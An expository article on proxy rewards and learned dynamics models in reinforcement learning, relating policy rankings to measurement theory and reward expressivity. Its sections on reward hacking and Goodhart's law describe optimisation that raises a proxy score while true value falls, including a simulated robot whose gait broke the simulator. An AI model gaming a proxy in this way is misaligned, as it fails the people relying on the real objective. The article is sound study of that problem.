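# When a proxy preserves the ranking of options and when no proxy can

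## Policies, values and proxies

A proxy is something a person measures and chooses by because the thing they care about is hard to measure. For example, an employer who wants capable staff may choose by exam marks. Whether the marks are good enough depends on who has applied. If there are two applicants, the employer has only one pair to compare and may well rank it correctly by marks. Two hundred applicants make 19,900 pairs, and one applicant who is good at exams and bad at the work is enough to make some of those rankings wrong.

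The same question arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Here the options are ways of acting, called policies, and the question is when a proxy ranks a set of policies in the same order as the true objective. Formal work since 2022 suggests that the answer depends mainly on how rich the set is. Measurement theory offers an older parallel. Its representation theorems give the conditions under which numbers can represent an order, and its uniqueness theorems establish how far the order determines those numbers.

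### States, actions and value

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in one of finitely many states, s, and the agent takes one of finitely many actions, a. The agent receives a reward, the number R(s, a), and the environment moves at random to a next state. The probabilities of that move depend only on the current state and action, and together they are called the dynamics.

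A discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps from the start by γᵗ. One can interpret γ as the probability that the process continues after each step. The expected length of a run is then 1/(1 − γ) steps, called the effective horizon, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The value of a policy, J(π), is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns. The true ordering is the ranking of policies by value under the true reward and true dynamics.

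Value has a second form, and nearly everything later depends on it. Start from the definition and write the expectation out as a sum over everything that could happen at each step:

J(π) = Σ over t of γᵗ × [ Σ over (s, a) of P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) × R(s, a) ]

The reward R(s, a) does not depend on t, so it can move outside the sum over time:

J(π) = Σ over (s, a) of R(s, a) × [ Σ over t of γᵗ × P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) ]

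We can regroup the terms this way because rewards are bounded and the weights γᵗ shrink geometrically. The bracket is now the visit count F(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, and contains no reward. Value is therefore the sum of visit counts weighted by reward, written J = ⟨R, F⟩. *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (2022) traces this formulation to work by Manne in 1960.

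A list of numbers is a possible set of visit counts only if the total count for each state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from the states and actions that lead to it. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) derives these flow equations and notes that they are linear, so the possible visit counts form a polytope, a convex body with flat faces. The paper also multiplies every count by 1 − γ, which turns the counts into probabilities without changing any ranking. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that every point of the polytope gives the visit counts of some policy.

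A policy can be recovered from its visit counts, because the probability of action a in state s is F(s, a) divided by the total count for s. This division fails only in states that the policy never reaches. Two policies that differ only in such states have the same visit counts, so every reward function of this kind gives them the same value.

### A two-state example

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses an environment small enough to work through by hand, with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, 0 and 1. From either state, action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 leads to state 1. The agent is equally likely to start in either state, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies, and πij denotes the one that takes action i in state 0 and action j in state 1.

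The policy π00 always chooses action 0. It starts in state 1 half the time, which adds 0.5 to the count for (1, 0), and it never returns to that state. It starts in state 0 the other half, which adds 0.5 to the count for (0, 0). From the next step on it is certain to be in state 0, which adds another 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, or 1, to that count. The totals are 1.5 for (0, 0) and 0.5 for (1, 0). The same method gives the counts for the other three policies. π01 stays in whichever state it starts in, π10 alternates between the states, and π11 moves to state 1 and stays there.

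| Policy | F(0, 0) | F(0, 1) | F(1, 0) | F(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π00 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| π01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| π10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| π11 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Each row sums to 2, the effective horizon. A policy's value under any reward is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for action 0 in state 0, 3 for action 1 in state 1 and 0 otherwise, so R = (1, 0, 0, 3) in column order. Then the true ordering of the four policies, from best to worst, is π11, π01, π00, π10, with values 4.5, 4, 1.5 and 0.

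### Where proxies come from

The formula J = ⟨R, F⟩ has two ingredients, and in practice a designer may have the wrong version of either.

Few people can write down a reward function that captures a complicated task, so it is common to learn one from human judgments, for instance by asking people which of two outputs is better and fitting a function to their answers. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) argues that one should usually treat the learned reward as a proxy for the objective, not as its definition. The right data can be hard to collect and interpret, and a learned reward that is accurate on the behaviour people judged may be inaccurate on the behaviour that training then produces.

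Another route is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what people do. It needs an assumption about how behaviour relates to wants, usually that people act optimally apart from some noise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that any such assumption will ever be quite right. For example, most methods model people as discounting the future by a constant factor per step, but much behavioural research finds that they do not. Even with a correct assumption, several rewards typically fit the same behaviour equally well.

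The other kind of proxy stands in for the environment's dynamics. Practice in the real world is slow and sometimes dangerous, so engineers fit a dynamics model, or world model, to recorded experience and let the agent plan or train inside it. The Dreamer series of agents and MuZero, a system that plays board games and Atari video games, work this way. Where there is little recorded experience, the model's probabilities are partly guesswork, and a policy can do well in the model by relying on the guesses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats such a model as a proxy that may or may not rank policies correctly, as Skalse and colleagues do with an imperfect reward.

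A wrong reward leaves every policy's visit counts unchanged and changes only the weights on them. Value is linear in those weights, so if a designer averages two reward functions, each policy's value is the average of its values under the two. Wrong dynamics change the visit counts, which are a nonlinear function of the dynamics.

In the two-state example, visit counts are not linear in the transition probabilities. In a learned model, action 0 in state 0 keeps the agent there with probability p and otherwise sends it to state 1. Under π01 the agent never returns from state 1, so the visit count for (0, 0) is 0.5 × (1 + p/2 + (p/2)² + …), which equals 1/(2 − p). At the true value, p = 1, the count is 1, and at p = 0 it is 0.5. Averaging the two models gives p = 0.5 and a count of about 0.67, whereas linearity would give 0.75. The difference arises because p applies again at every step the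 agent spends in state 0, so the sum contains higher powers of p. Arguments about rewards that rely on linearity therefore do not carry over to dynamics unchanged.

### Why the whole ranking matters

If training always found the policy that the proxy ranks highest, and that policy were truly the best, the proxy's errors in ranking the other policies would do no harm.

In the two-state example, a proxy reward of (0, 4, 0, 3) gives π11 a value of 6.5, π10 a value of 4, π01 a value of 3 and π00 a value of 0. The best policy is π11, as it is under the true reward, but the second best is π10, which is the worst of the four under the true reward. The two rewards rank π01 and π10 in strictly opposite orders, which makes this pair a strict reversal. If a training run moves from π01 to π10 and stops there, the proxy value rises from 3 to 4 while the true value falls from 4 to 0, and the agreement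 on the best policy does nothing to prevent this loss.

Skalse and colleagues define optimisation as a search that produces a sequence of candidate policies and tends to move towards higher proxy value, but may not reach the best one. They make no assumption about the search's path, because the behaviour of large-scale training is poorly understood and its results are often well below optimal. Training can also reach unfamiliar policies. They cite work on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, in which better tuning of the training procedure produced a cartwheeling gait that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

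Karwowski and colleagues measured how true value changes as a policy is optimised harder for a proxy. They built thousands of small environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated processes, and drew a true reward and a second reward for each. They blended the two to make proxies at varying distances from the true reward, then solved for policies under each proxy at increasing levels of optimisation pressure, from nearly random behaviour to nearly optimal. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true value peaked before full pressure and then fell. This pattern therefore doesn't require an unusual environment, but its frequency here depends on how they drew the rewards and is weak evidence of how often it occurs in deployed systems.

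Their explanation is geometric. It treats training as a path through the polytope of visit counts that always climbs the proxy as steeply as it can. In the interior, the path follows the proxy's direction, and true value also rises if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. When the path meets a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow that face. True value may fall in the new direction, although the proxy is still rising. The path can turn again at later faces, and true value may fall after any of these turns.

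A matching optimum is therefore weak evidence about what training will produce. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that two rewards with the same optimal policies need not lead training to the same distribution of learned policies. Training results can differ even when two rewards rank all policies identically. The paper notes that reward shaping, which adds hints to a reward without changing the order of policies, often speeds up learning and so changes which policy the agent has reached after a fixed amount of training. An identical ranking does guarantee that a policy change that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

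People who build dynamics models usually judge them by the size of their prediction errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* instead examines whether a model preserves the ranking of policies by value across the whole policy set. A model can predict well on average and still rank two policies of similar value in the wrong order.

### Which policies are in the set

Skalse and colleagues concede that requiring the right order on every pair of policies may be too strict, since many of the misranked pairs would almost never come up in training. One response is to compare fewer policies. Every claim about agreement depends on which policies are compared, and three kinds of policy set recur in the literature.

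The simplest set of policies is a finite list, such as a dozen trained systems from which a company must pick one. The deterministic policies of a finite environment also form a finite list, but it is usually long. The two-state example has only four, while an environment with ten states and four actions has more than a million.

Allowing mixtures turns the list of policies into a continuum. Mixing two policies means tossing a weighted coin once at the start to choose one, then following it throughout. A mixture's visit counts and value are the weighted averages of the two policies' counts and values. An even mixture of π00 and π11 has counts (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75) and, under the true reward (1, 0, 0, 3), a value of 3, halfway between their values of 1.5 and 4.5.

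The third kind is the set of all stationary policies, which are rules whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Averaging the action probabilities of two such policies differs from mixing the policies. Skalse and colleagues compare mixing to choosing left or right once in a hallway and continuing that way, and averaging to choosing again at every step. Averaging π00 and π11 gives a policy that picks each action half the time. Its visit counts are 0.5 everywhere and its value is 2, not 3.

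Yet some stationary policy matches the mixture. Dividing the mixture's counts by the total for each state gives a policy that stays in its current state with probability 0.75, and that policy has the counts (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75). In general, as Karwowski and colleagues set out, the possible visit counts of stationary policies are exactly the weighted averages of the deterministic policies' counts. In the two-state example, these counts fill a flat, kite-shaped region whose corners are the counts of the four deterministic policies.

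Stationary policies are therefore nearly equivalent to mixtures of the deterministic policies when the proxy is a reward, but not when it is a dynamics model, because the stationary policy that matches a mixture depends on the dynamics. If a learned model swapped the effects of the two actions, so that action 0 led to state 1, the stationary policy that matched the even mixture of π00 and π11 would take action 0 in state 0 with probability 0.25 instead of 0.75. No single stationary policy would match the mixture under both the learned model and the true dynamics.

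## When numbers represent an order, and how far the order fixes them

A person can rank policies without using numbers. In the two-state example, the ranking from best to worst is π11, π01, π00, π10. The values 4.5, 4, 1.5 and 0 record this ranking, but 4, 3, 2 and 1 would do so equally well. Measurement theory makes precise how freely the numbers can be chosen.

*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) defines a relational structure as a set together with one or more relations among its members, such as the people now living with the relation "was born before", or the real numbers with the relation "less than". To measure the members of a set is to find an order-preserving map, or homomorphism, φ that gives each member a number, so that the relation holds between two members exactly when the matching relation holds between their numbers. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial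 Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes treating AI evaluation this way. For example, the set could be AI systems and the relation "is at least as capable as".

### Orders that numbers can represent

Let a ≽ b mean that a is at least as good as b. If b ≽ a also holds, the two are tied. Otherwise, a is strictly better, written a ≻ b. A map φ represents the order if a ≽ b exactly when φ(a) ≥ φ(b). On a finite set, such a map exists whenever the order is connected, meaning that a ≽ b or b ≽ a for every pair, and transitive, meaning that a ≽ b and b ≽ c imply a ≽ c.

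To prove this, let φ(a) be the number of items that a is at least as good as, including a itself. If a ≽ b, then by transitivity a is at least as good as everything that b is at least as good as, so φ(a) ≥ φ(b). If a ≽ b fails, then b ≽ a by connectedness, so b's count includes every item in a's count. It also includes b itself, which a's count leaves out, so φ(b) > φ(a). The numbers therefore agree with the order on every pair. In the two-state example, the counts are 4, 3, 2 and 1. If two of the four policies were tied for first place, both would get 4.

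An order can be represented by numbers only if it is connected and transitive, because "greater than or equal to" is both. Real judgments can break transitivity when they include ties. Suppes and Zinnes describe a listener who finds tone a just as loud as tone b, and b just as loud as c, but a definitely louder than c. The two ties would require all three tones to have the same number. For finite sets of such judgments, they prove a weaker theorem, in which one tone is definitely louder than another when its number is greater by more than a fixed threshold.

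Counting fails on an infinite set, where an item may be at least as good as infinitely many others. If the set is countable, meaning its items can be listed as a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, Suppes and Zinnes assign numbers one item at a time. The first item gets 0. A later item that ties with an earlier one gets the same number. Any other item gets a larger number than all its predecessors if it ranks above them all, a smaller one if it ranks below them all, and otherwise a number between those of its nearest neighbours. A suitable number always exists because there is another number between any two.

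Larger sets can have orders that no real numbers represent. One example is the lexicographic order on the unit square, which ranks points (x, y) by x and uses y only to break ties. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by the first letter and then the second. In a ranking of policies, x might be the probability of avoiding an accident and y a score for speed.

Suppose some function φ represented this order. For each x, the point (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so there is a fraction in the gap between φ(x, 0) and φ(x, 1). If x′ is greater than x, then (x′, 0) ranks above (x, 1), so the gap for x′ lies above the gap for x, and the fractions for different values of x are different. But there are only countably many fractions and uncountably many values of x between 0 and 1, so φ cannot exist.

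The same rule applied to a dozen policies gives a finite order, which the counting method can represent. The rule has no representation on the square only because the square contains too many options. In general, a connected and transitive order has a representation if and only if the set contains a countable subset such that, whenever a ≻ b, some member c of the subset satisfies a ≽ c ≽ b. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, trace this result to the mathematician Georg Cantor in 1895.

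### Scale types

Suppose φ and φ′ both represent the same order, and let f be the function that sends each number φ(a) to φ′(a). If φ(a) = φ(b), then a and b are tied and φ′(a) = φ′(b), so f is well defined. If φ(a) > φ(b), then a ≻ b and φ′(a) > φ′(b), so f is strictly increasing. Conversely, applying any strictly increasing function to φ gives another representation. This is the uniqueness theorem for orders, and numbers that are fixed only up to a strictly increasing function form an ordinal scale.

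Other kinds of measurement allow fewer changes to the numbers. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every temperature by 1.8 and adds 32. A scale that allows only changes of this form, φ′ = αφ + β with α > 0, is an interval scale. Subtracting one temperature from another cancels β, and dividing one difference by another cancels α, so ratios of differences stay the same. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the classification of scales by the changes they allow.

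| Scale | Permitted changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | order | hardness of minerals by scratch test |
| Interval | αφ + β, with α > 0 | ratios of differences | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | αφ, with α > 0 | ratios | mass |
| Absolute | none | the numbers themselves | a count of people in a room |

Mass has a ratio scale because objects can be combined on a pan balance as well as compared, and the number assigned to a combination must equal the sum of the numbers assigned to its parts. The physicist Norman Campbell held that all fundamental measurement needs a physical operation for combining objects. Narens and Luce recount that in 1940 a majority of a British scientific commission declared fundamental measurement in psychology impossible because psychologists had no such operation. Later theorists showed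 that other kinds of comparison also give interval scales, and two of them matter for ranking policies.

### Comparing differences

One way to get an interval scale is to order the differences between items as well as the items themselves. The person judges whether the step from b to a is at least as large as the step from d to c, and the numbers must satisfy φ(a) − φ(b) ≥ φ(c) − φ(d) exactly when it is. Suppes and Zinnes suggest inferring the order of the differences from what people would pay to replace one object with another, or from how often they choose one over the other.

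They give seven axioms for such judgments. Four are consistency conditions, for example that the ordering of differences is connected and transitive. The other three require enough items that one lies exactly midway between any two and others match certain differences. One of these three is also an Archimedean axiom, which requires that enough copies of any difference, however small, add up to more than any other difference.

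Once two items have the numbers 0 and 1, their midpoint must be 0.5, and the midpoints of the two halves must be 0.25 and 0.75. After ten rounds of halving, neighbouring items are 1/1024 apart, and any other item in the range lies between two of them. Repeated halving therefore fixes every number except the first two, which set the zero and the unit.

### Mixtures and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

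Comparisons of gambles can fix the numbers to the same extent as comparisons of differences, without anyone judging differences directly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the classic treatment in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, call it the first evidence of a form of measurement other than the additive kind used in physics.

Take a finite set of outcomes. A lottery p assigns each outcome x a probability p(x), and λp + (1 − λ)q is the lottery that results from playing p with probability λ and q otherwise. In the form now usual, the axioms apply to a ranking ≽ of all the lotteries on these outcomes:

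1. Completeness: for all p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
2. Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
3. Independence: for all p, q and r and every λ with 0 < λ ≤ 1, p ≽ q if and only if λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r.
4. Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, there are λ and μ strictly between 0 and 1 such that λp + (1 − λ)r ≻ q ≻ μp + (1 − μ)r.

The theorem is that a ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x). Another function u′ represents the ranking in this way if and only if u′ = αu + β for some α > 0, so utility is on an interval scale.

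Under independence, mixing each of two lotteries with the same chance of r doesn't change their ranking, because the shared part doesn't affect the comparison. Continuity rules out lexicographic preferences, such as those in which no improvement in speed could make up for even the smallest added risk of an accident.

To construct the utilities, let b be the best outcome and w the worst, and suppose they are not tied. By independence, a gamble between b and w gets better as the probability of b rises. By continuity, some probability of b makes the gamble tie with any given lottery p, and only one does because the gamble keeps getting better. That probability is the utility U(p). For example, an outcome that ties with a 70% chance of b and a 30% chance of w has a utility of 0.7.

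When p and q are mixed with weights λ and 1 − λ, independence lets one replace each with the gamble between b and w that it ties with. The result is a single gamble between b and w that gives b with probability λU(p) + (1 − λ)U(q). So the utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of the lotteries in it. Since every lottery is a mixture of sure outcomes, U(p) is the expected utility of p.

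If V is any other expected-utility representation, p ties with a gamble that gives b with probability U(p) and w otherwise, so V(p) = V(w) + [V(b) − V(w)] × U(p). V is therefore a positive multiple of U plus a constant. The cube of U also ranks every lottery correctly, but it is not an expected utility, because its value for a mixture of lotteries is not generally the probability-weighted average of its values for those lotteries. The order and this averaging requirement together determine the interval scale.

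The theorem is controversial as a description of people, and Luce and Suppes report a long line of experiments that cast doubt on the axioms. For policies ranked by value, independence follows from arithmetic, because the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its policies. J therefore has the form the theorem requires, with whole policies in place of outcomes.

### Meaningful statements

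Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted change of scale. Suppose Monday's maximum temperature is 100 °F and Tuesday's is 110 °F. Tuesday's maximum is 1.10 times Monday's in Fahrenheit but about 1.15 times Monday's in Celsius, so calling Tuesday 10% hotter is not meaningful. By contrast, if three days have maxima of 60, 79 and 99 °F, the successive rises are 19 and 20 °F, and their ratio is 0.95 on both scales.

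Averages of ordinal scores are not meaningful in this sense. Suppose policy A is equally likely to lead to an outcome scored 1 or an outcome scored 6, and policy B always leads to an outcome scored 3. The means are 3.5 and 3, so A looks better. If the scores record only the order of the outcomes, 1, 5 and 6 would serve just as well as 1, 3 and 6. The means are then 3.5 and 5, so B looks better. If the scores were on an interval scale, every permitted change would turn the means into 3.5α + β and 3α + β, and A would stay ahead.

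Likewise, the order of the rewards does not determine the order of the policies, because a policy's value is an expectation. In the two-state example, the true reward (1, 0, 0, 3) gives π11 a value of 4.5 and π01 a value of 4. The reward (2, 0, 0, 3) puts the four state-action pairs in the same order, ties included, but it raises the value of π01 to 5 and leaves π11 at 4.5, so the best two policies swap places.

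Applying a strictly increasing function to J preserves the ranking because J is already an average, but applying one to the rewards can change the ranking because they are averaged afterwards.

Narens and Luce write that it is unclear when invariance under permitted changes is an adequate test of whether a scientific statement is meaningful. The test does detect a real error in the comparison of averages, where the conclusion about A and B depended on a choice of numbers that nothing in the data supported.

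### Axioms about the supply of options

Transitivity is a necessary axiom, which means that it must hold if a representation exists. Measurement theorists call the existence of midpoints a structural axiom. It restricts the theorem to sets of judgments rich enough to contain midpoints, although numbers can also represent some sets without them.

The most important structural axioms are solvability axioms, which require that certain equations have solutions within the set. Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık (2022), in *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology*, define two versions for options with several components. Unrestricted solvability means that one can always match a given option by adjusting a single component of another. Restricted solvability guarantees a match only if some settings of that component are too high and others too low.

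Loudness shows why the weaker version is useful. The loudness of a pure tone depends on its intensity and frequency. Narens and Luce note that adjusting the frequency of a faint tone may never make it as loud as a strong one, because human hearing has limits. But if one frequency makes the faint tone too loud and another makes it too soft, some frequency between them plausibly makes the two tones equally loud.

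Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which even restricted solvability fails. Each option is a pair of numbers, ranked by their sum, and the second number must be rational. The option (√2, 0) ranks between (0, 0) and (0, 2), but no option (0, x) can match it, because x would have to be √2, which is irrational. Yet the sum represents this order exactly, so solvability is not a necessary axiom.

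The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has a corresponding requirement, which is easy to miss because it is part of the definition of the set being ranked. The ranking has to cover every lottery, with every possible probability, so there is always some gamble between b and w that matches a given outcome.

Finite sets of options usually lack this richness, so the data constrain the numbers less tightly. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of three items with the numbers 1, 1.5 and 3, where the data include the order of the differences. If the first two numbers stay fixed, the third can be anything above 2, because the only requirement is that the upper gap exceed the lower gap of 0.5. With 20 or more items, and no gaps much larger or smaller than the rest, they expect the scale to be close to an interval scale.

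Finitely many strict comparisons cannot fix the numbers exactly, because each comparison is a strict inequality, and numbers that satisfy them all can be changed slightly and still satisfy them. Exact ties are equations, so they can remove this freedom. According to *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988), differences between neighbouring items can become unique when there are enough equality comparisons.

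A small, well-chosen set can therefore leave little freedom in the numbers that represent it. Luce and Suppes describe a finite set of objects that all balance one another on a scale. The weight of any group must then be the number of objects in it times a unit, so only the unit can be chosen freely.

When the data include more than an order, a numerical representation may not exist, even for a finite set. Suppes and Zinnes report that no simple finite list of axioms picks out all the finite sets of difference judgments that numbers can represent.

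### Can a real set of options be rich enough?

The main objection to structural axioms is that no real set of options satisfies them. Nobody has compared infinitely many tones or lotteries. People cannot detect very small differences, so an apparent tie may not be an exact one. Solvability is hard to test, since failing to find a match does not prove that none exists. If the uniqueness theorems rest on these axioms, a critic can say that the precision of an interval scale comes from the theorist's assumptions, not the data.

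Defenders reply that a real set can come close enough. A chemist weighs an unknown sample against a finite box of standard weights, and the smallest step between the weights limits the error. Suppes and Zinnes propose doing the same for pitch or loudness with a set of equally spaced tones. Other tones fall between neighbours in the set, and closer spacing locates them more precisely. According to Narens and Luce, researchers carried out constructions of this general kind for loudness in the 1970s. Theorists have also weakened the axioms, and restricted solvability is often enough where they once assumed unrestricted solvability.

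The reply works best where someone can add options at will, and less well where the options are fixed. Weakening the axioms also has drawbacks. Ghosh and colleagues quote Luce and Narens, who admitted in 1983 that they had once thought weakening solvability was largely a technical matter and had since found this to be false.

If a company choosing among a dozen trained policies knows only their order, any twelve numbers in that order represent it equally well. The company can create more options by mixing policies, and each comparison of a policy with a mixture narrows the range of possible values. To learn that a policy lies 70% of the way from the worst to the best, rather than 69%, the company must distinguish between two mixtures whose values differ by 1% of the gap between worst and best.

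## Which orderings of policies a reward function can represent

Each policy's value is a sum of the same rewards, weighted by that policy's visit counts, so a reward function cannot set the values of different policies independently. Policies with related visit counts have related values, so there are rankings that no reward function can represent. If a designer wants one of these rankings, any reward function will order at least one pair of policies incorrectly, no matter how much data is used to learn it.

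### A test with linear inequalities

Suppose a designer has ranked a finite set of policies. Each strict preference π ≻ π′ requires J(π) > J(π′). Since J = ⟨R, F⟩, this is the same as

⟨R, F(π) − F(π′)⟩ > 0

Two policies tie when the difference between their expected returns is 0. The environment and the policies determine the visit counts, so the ranking becomes a list of linear inequalities and equations whose only unknowns are the rewards R(s, a).

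Such a list can be inconsistent. Suppose a ranking has no ties, and some weighted sum of the required differences F(π) − F(π′) is zero for every state and action, with no weight negative and at least one positive. Then no reward can satisfy the list, because a total of positive terms would have to equal zero. By the theorem of the alternative, this is the only obstacle: if no such weighted sum exists, some reward represents the ranking.

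To see why, consider all the weighted averages of the required differences. They form a convex body, and if none of them is zero, the body does not contain the origin. Let R be the point of the body nearest the origin. Every point d in the body then satisfies ⟨R, d⟩ ≥ ⟨R, R⟩ > 0, since otherwise a small step from R towards d would reach a point of the body closer to the origin. So R, used as a reward function, puts every pair in the required order. The theorem also holds for rankings with ties, provided the weights on the tied differences can have either sign.

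The logician Dana Scott published a version for vectors of rational numbers in 1964, to settle when judgments that one event is at least as likely as another can come from probabilities. *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023) sets out his condition, which uses lists in place of weights. For policies, the condition applies to any two lists of equal length, with repeats allowed, whose visit counts add up to the same total. If every policy in the first list is at least as good as the policy in the same position in the second, every pair must be a tie.

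A cycle π1 ≻ π2 ≻ π3 ≻ π1 fails the condition because the lists (π1, π2, π3) and (π2, π3, π1) contain the same policies. A ranking must therefore be transitive, but transitivity is not enough, since longer lists can reveal conflicts in a transitive ranking.

### Twelve of the 24 orderings

In the two-state example, the visit counts of π00 and π11 add up to (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5). So do 1.5 times the counts of π01 plus 0.5 times the counts of π10. Every reward function therefore satisfies

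J(π00) + J(π11) = 1.5 J(π01) + 0.5 J(π10)

Under the true reward, both sides of the identity equal 6. Four policies have 24 strict orderings, and Skalse and colleagues found by computer that rewards can represent only 12 of them. The identity rules out the other 12.

No reward function can represent the ordering π00 ≻ π11 ≻ π01 ≻ π10. Halving the identity shows that an even mixture of π00 and π11 has the same value as a mixture of 75% π01 and 25% π10, but its value would have to be higher if π00 and π11 were both better than π01 and π10. The same argument excludes all eight orderings that put π00 and π11 together at the top or at the bottom.

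The ordering π00 ≻ π10 ≻ π11 ≻ π01 looks more innocent, since the two pairs alternate. But it requires π00 to beat π10, π11 to beat π01, and π10 to beat π01. Give these three differences the weights 1, 1 and 0.5:

[J(π00) − J(π10)] + [J(π11) − J(π01)] + 0.5 [J(π10) − J(π01)] = J(π00) + J(π11) − 1.5 J(π01) − 0.5 J(π10) = 0

Three positive numbers cannot add up to zero, so no reward function represents this ordering. Swapping π00 with π11, reversing the whole ordering, or doing both gives the last three excluded orderings.

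Changing the discount factor would not make the first group representable. Repeating the calculation for any γ gives weights of 1 + γ on π01 and 1 − γ on π10, so π00 and π11 can never both rank above the other two. When γ = 0, both weights are 1 and only eight orderings can be represented.

### Rewards as directions on a circle

A reward function in this example consists of four numbers, but some changes to them raise every policy's value by the same amount and so leave the ranking unchanged. Adding 1 to all four rewards raises every policy's value by 2. Adding 1, 2, −1 and 0, in column order, raises every policy's value by 1. Ignoring these two changes leaves two dimensions, the same number as the flat kite of visit counts. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't affect the ranking either, so only the reward's direction in the plane of the kite matters. Apart from rewards that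 give every policy the same value, each reward corresponds to a point on a circle, and the best policy is the one farthest in the reward's direction.

As the direction turns through a full circle, any two policies tie at two opposite points, where the direction is perpendicular to the line joining them. Four policies make six pairs, and no two of the joining lines are parallel, so ties occur at 12 different points. These points divide the circle into 12 arcs, each with one ordering. At each boundary between arcs, two neighbours in the ranking swap places, and half a turn reverses the whole ranking.

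| Ordering, best first | Ordering on the opposite arc |
|---|---|
| π11, π01, π00, π10 | π10, π00, π01, π11 |
| π11, π01, π10, π00 | π00, π10, π01, π11 |
| π11, π10, π01, π00 | π00, π01, π10, π11 |
| π10, π11, π01, π00 | π00, π01, π11, π10 |
| π10, π11, π00, π01 | π01, π00, π11, π10 |
| π10, π00, π11, π01 | π01, π11, π00, π10 |

The entries go once around the circle, down the left column and then down the right. The true reward lies on the arc in the top left.

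Adding policies to the comparison divides the circle into more arcs. A set of n policies has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and so at most n(n − 1) arcs, while there are n! strict orderings. Rewards can therefore represent at most 20 of the 120 orderings of five policies, and at most 90 of the 3,628,800 orderings of ten. The arcs also get narrower on average, which leaves less room for a proxy that differs from the true reward but still ranks every pair correctly. In larger environments, a sphere replaces the circle. With |S| states, all reachable, and |A| actions, the visit counts fill a region of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, or 2 in this example.

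### Tasks that no reward expresses

Few designers would need an ordering like π00 ≻ π10 ≻ π11 ≻ π01. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) looked for tasks that someone might plausibly want but that cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the current step. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of the sequences of states and actions that policies produce. They found inexpressible tasks of all three kinds.

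One task is to take a different action in each of two states. In the two-state example, a reward function for this task would have to make π01 and π10 the only optimal policies. If both have the highest value, v, the identity gives J(π00) + J(π11) = 2v. Neither term can exceed v, so both equal v, and the two unwanted policies are also optimal.

Another task is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No reward can make exactly the policies that do this optimal, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general reason. Every reward determines a set of best actions in each state, and a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only those actions. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal, then left and up are both among the best actions in every state, so a policy that zigzags between them is optimal too. A reward also can't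 make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, since always playing rock would also be optimal.

Abel and colleagues also turned the linear inequalities into an algorithm. It treats the rewards as unknowns and finds the largest margin by which the value of every preferred policy can exceed that of its alternative. If no positive margin is possible, no reward expresses the task. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of comparisons, although a full ranking of deterministic policies can be enormous. The algorithm requires rewards that can take any real value. If the designer may use only rewards of 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

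Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on small environments, most with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly all settings, rewards could not express some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to how often rewards cannot express real tasks, because people's goals usually have more structure. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which may matter more in practice. Each environment has its own visit counts and so adds its own inequalities.

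Designers can also state objectives in other ways. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of them by the policy orderings each can express. A reward machine, for example, adds a small memory, so the reward for a step can depend on what came before. Linear temporal logic scores a policy by the probability that a formula such as "eventually reach the goal" comes true. Each can express a task that the other cannot. The most expressive formalisms can express nearly any ordering, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise them in general.

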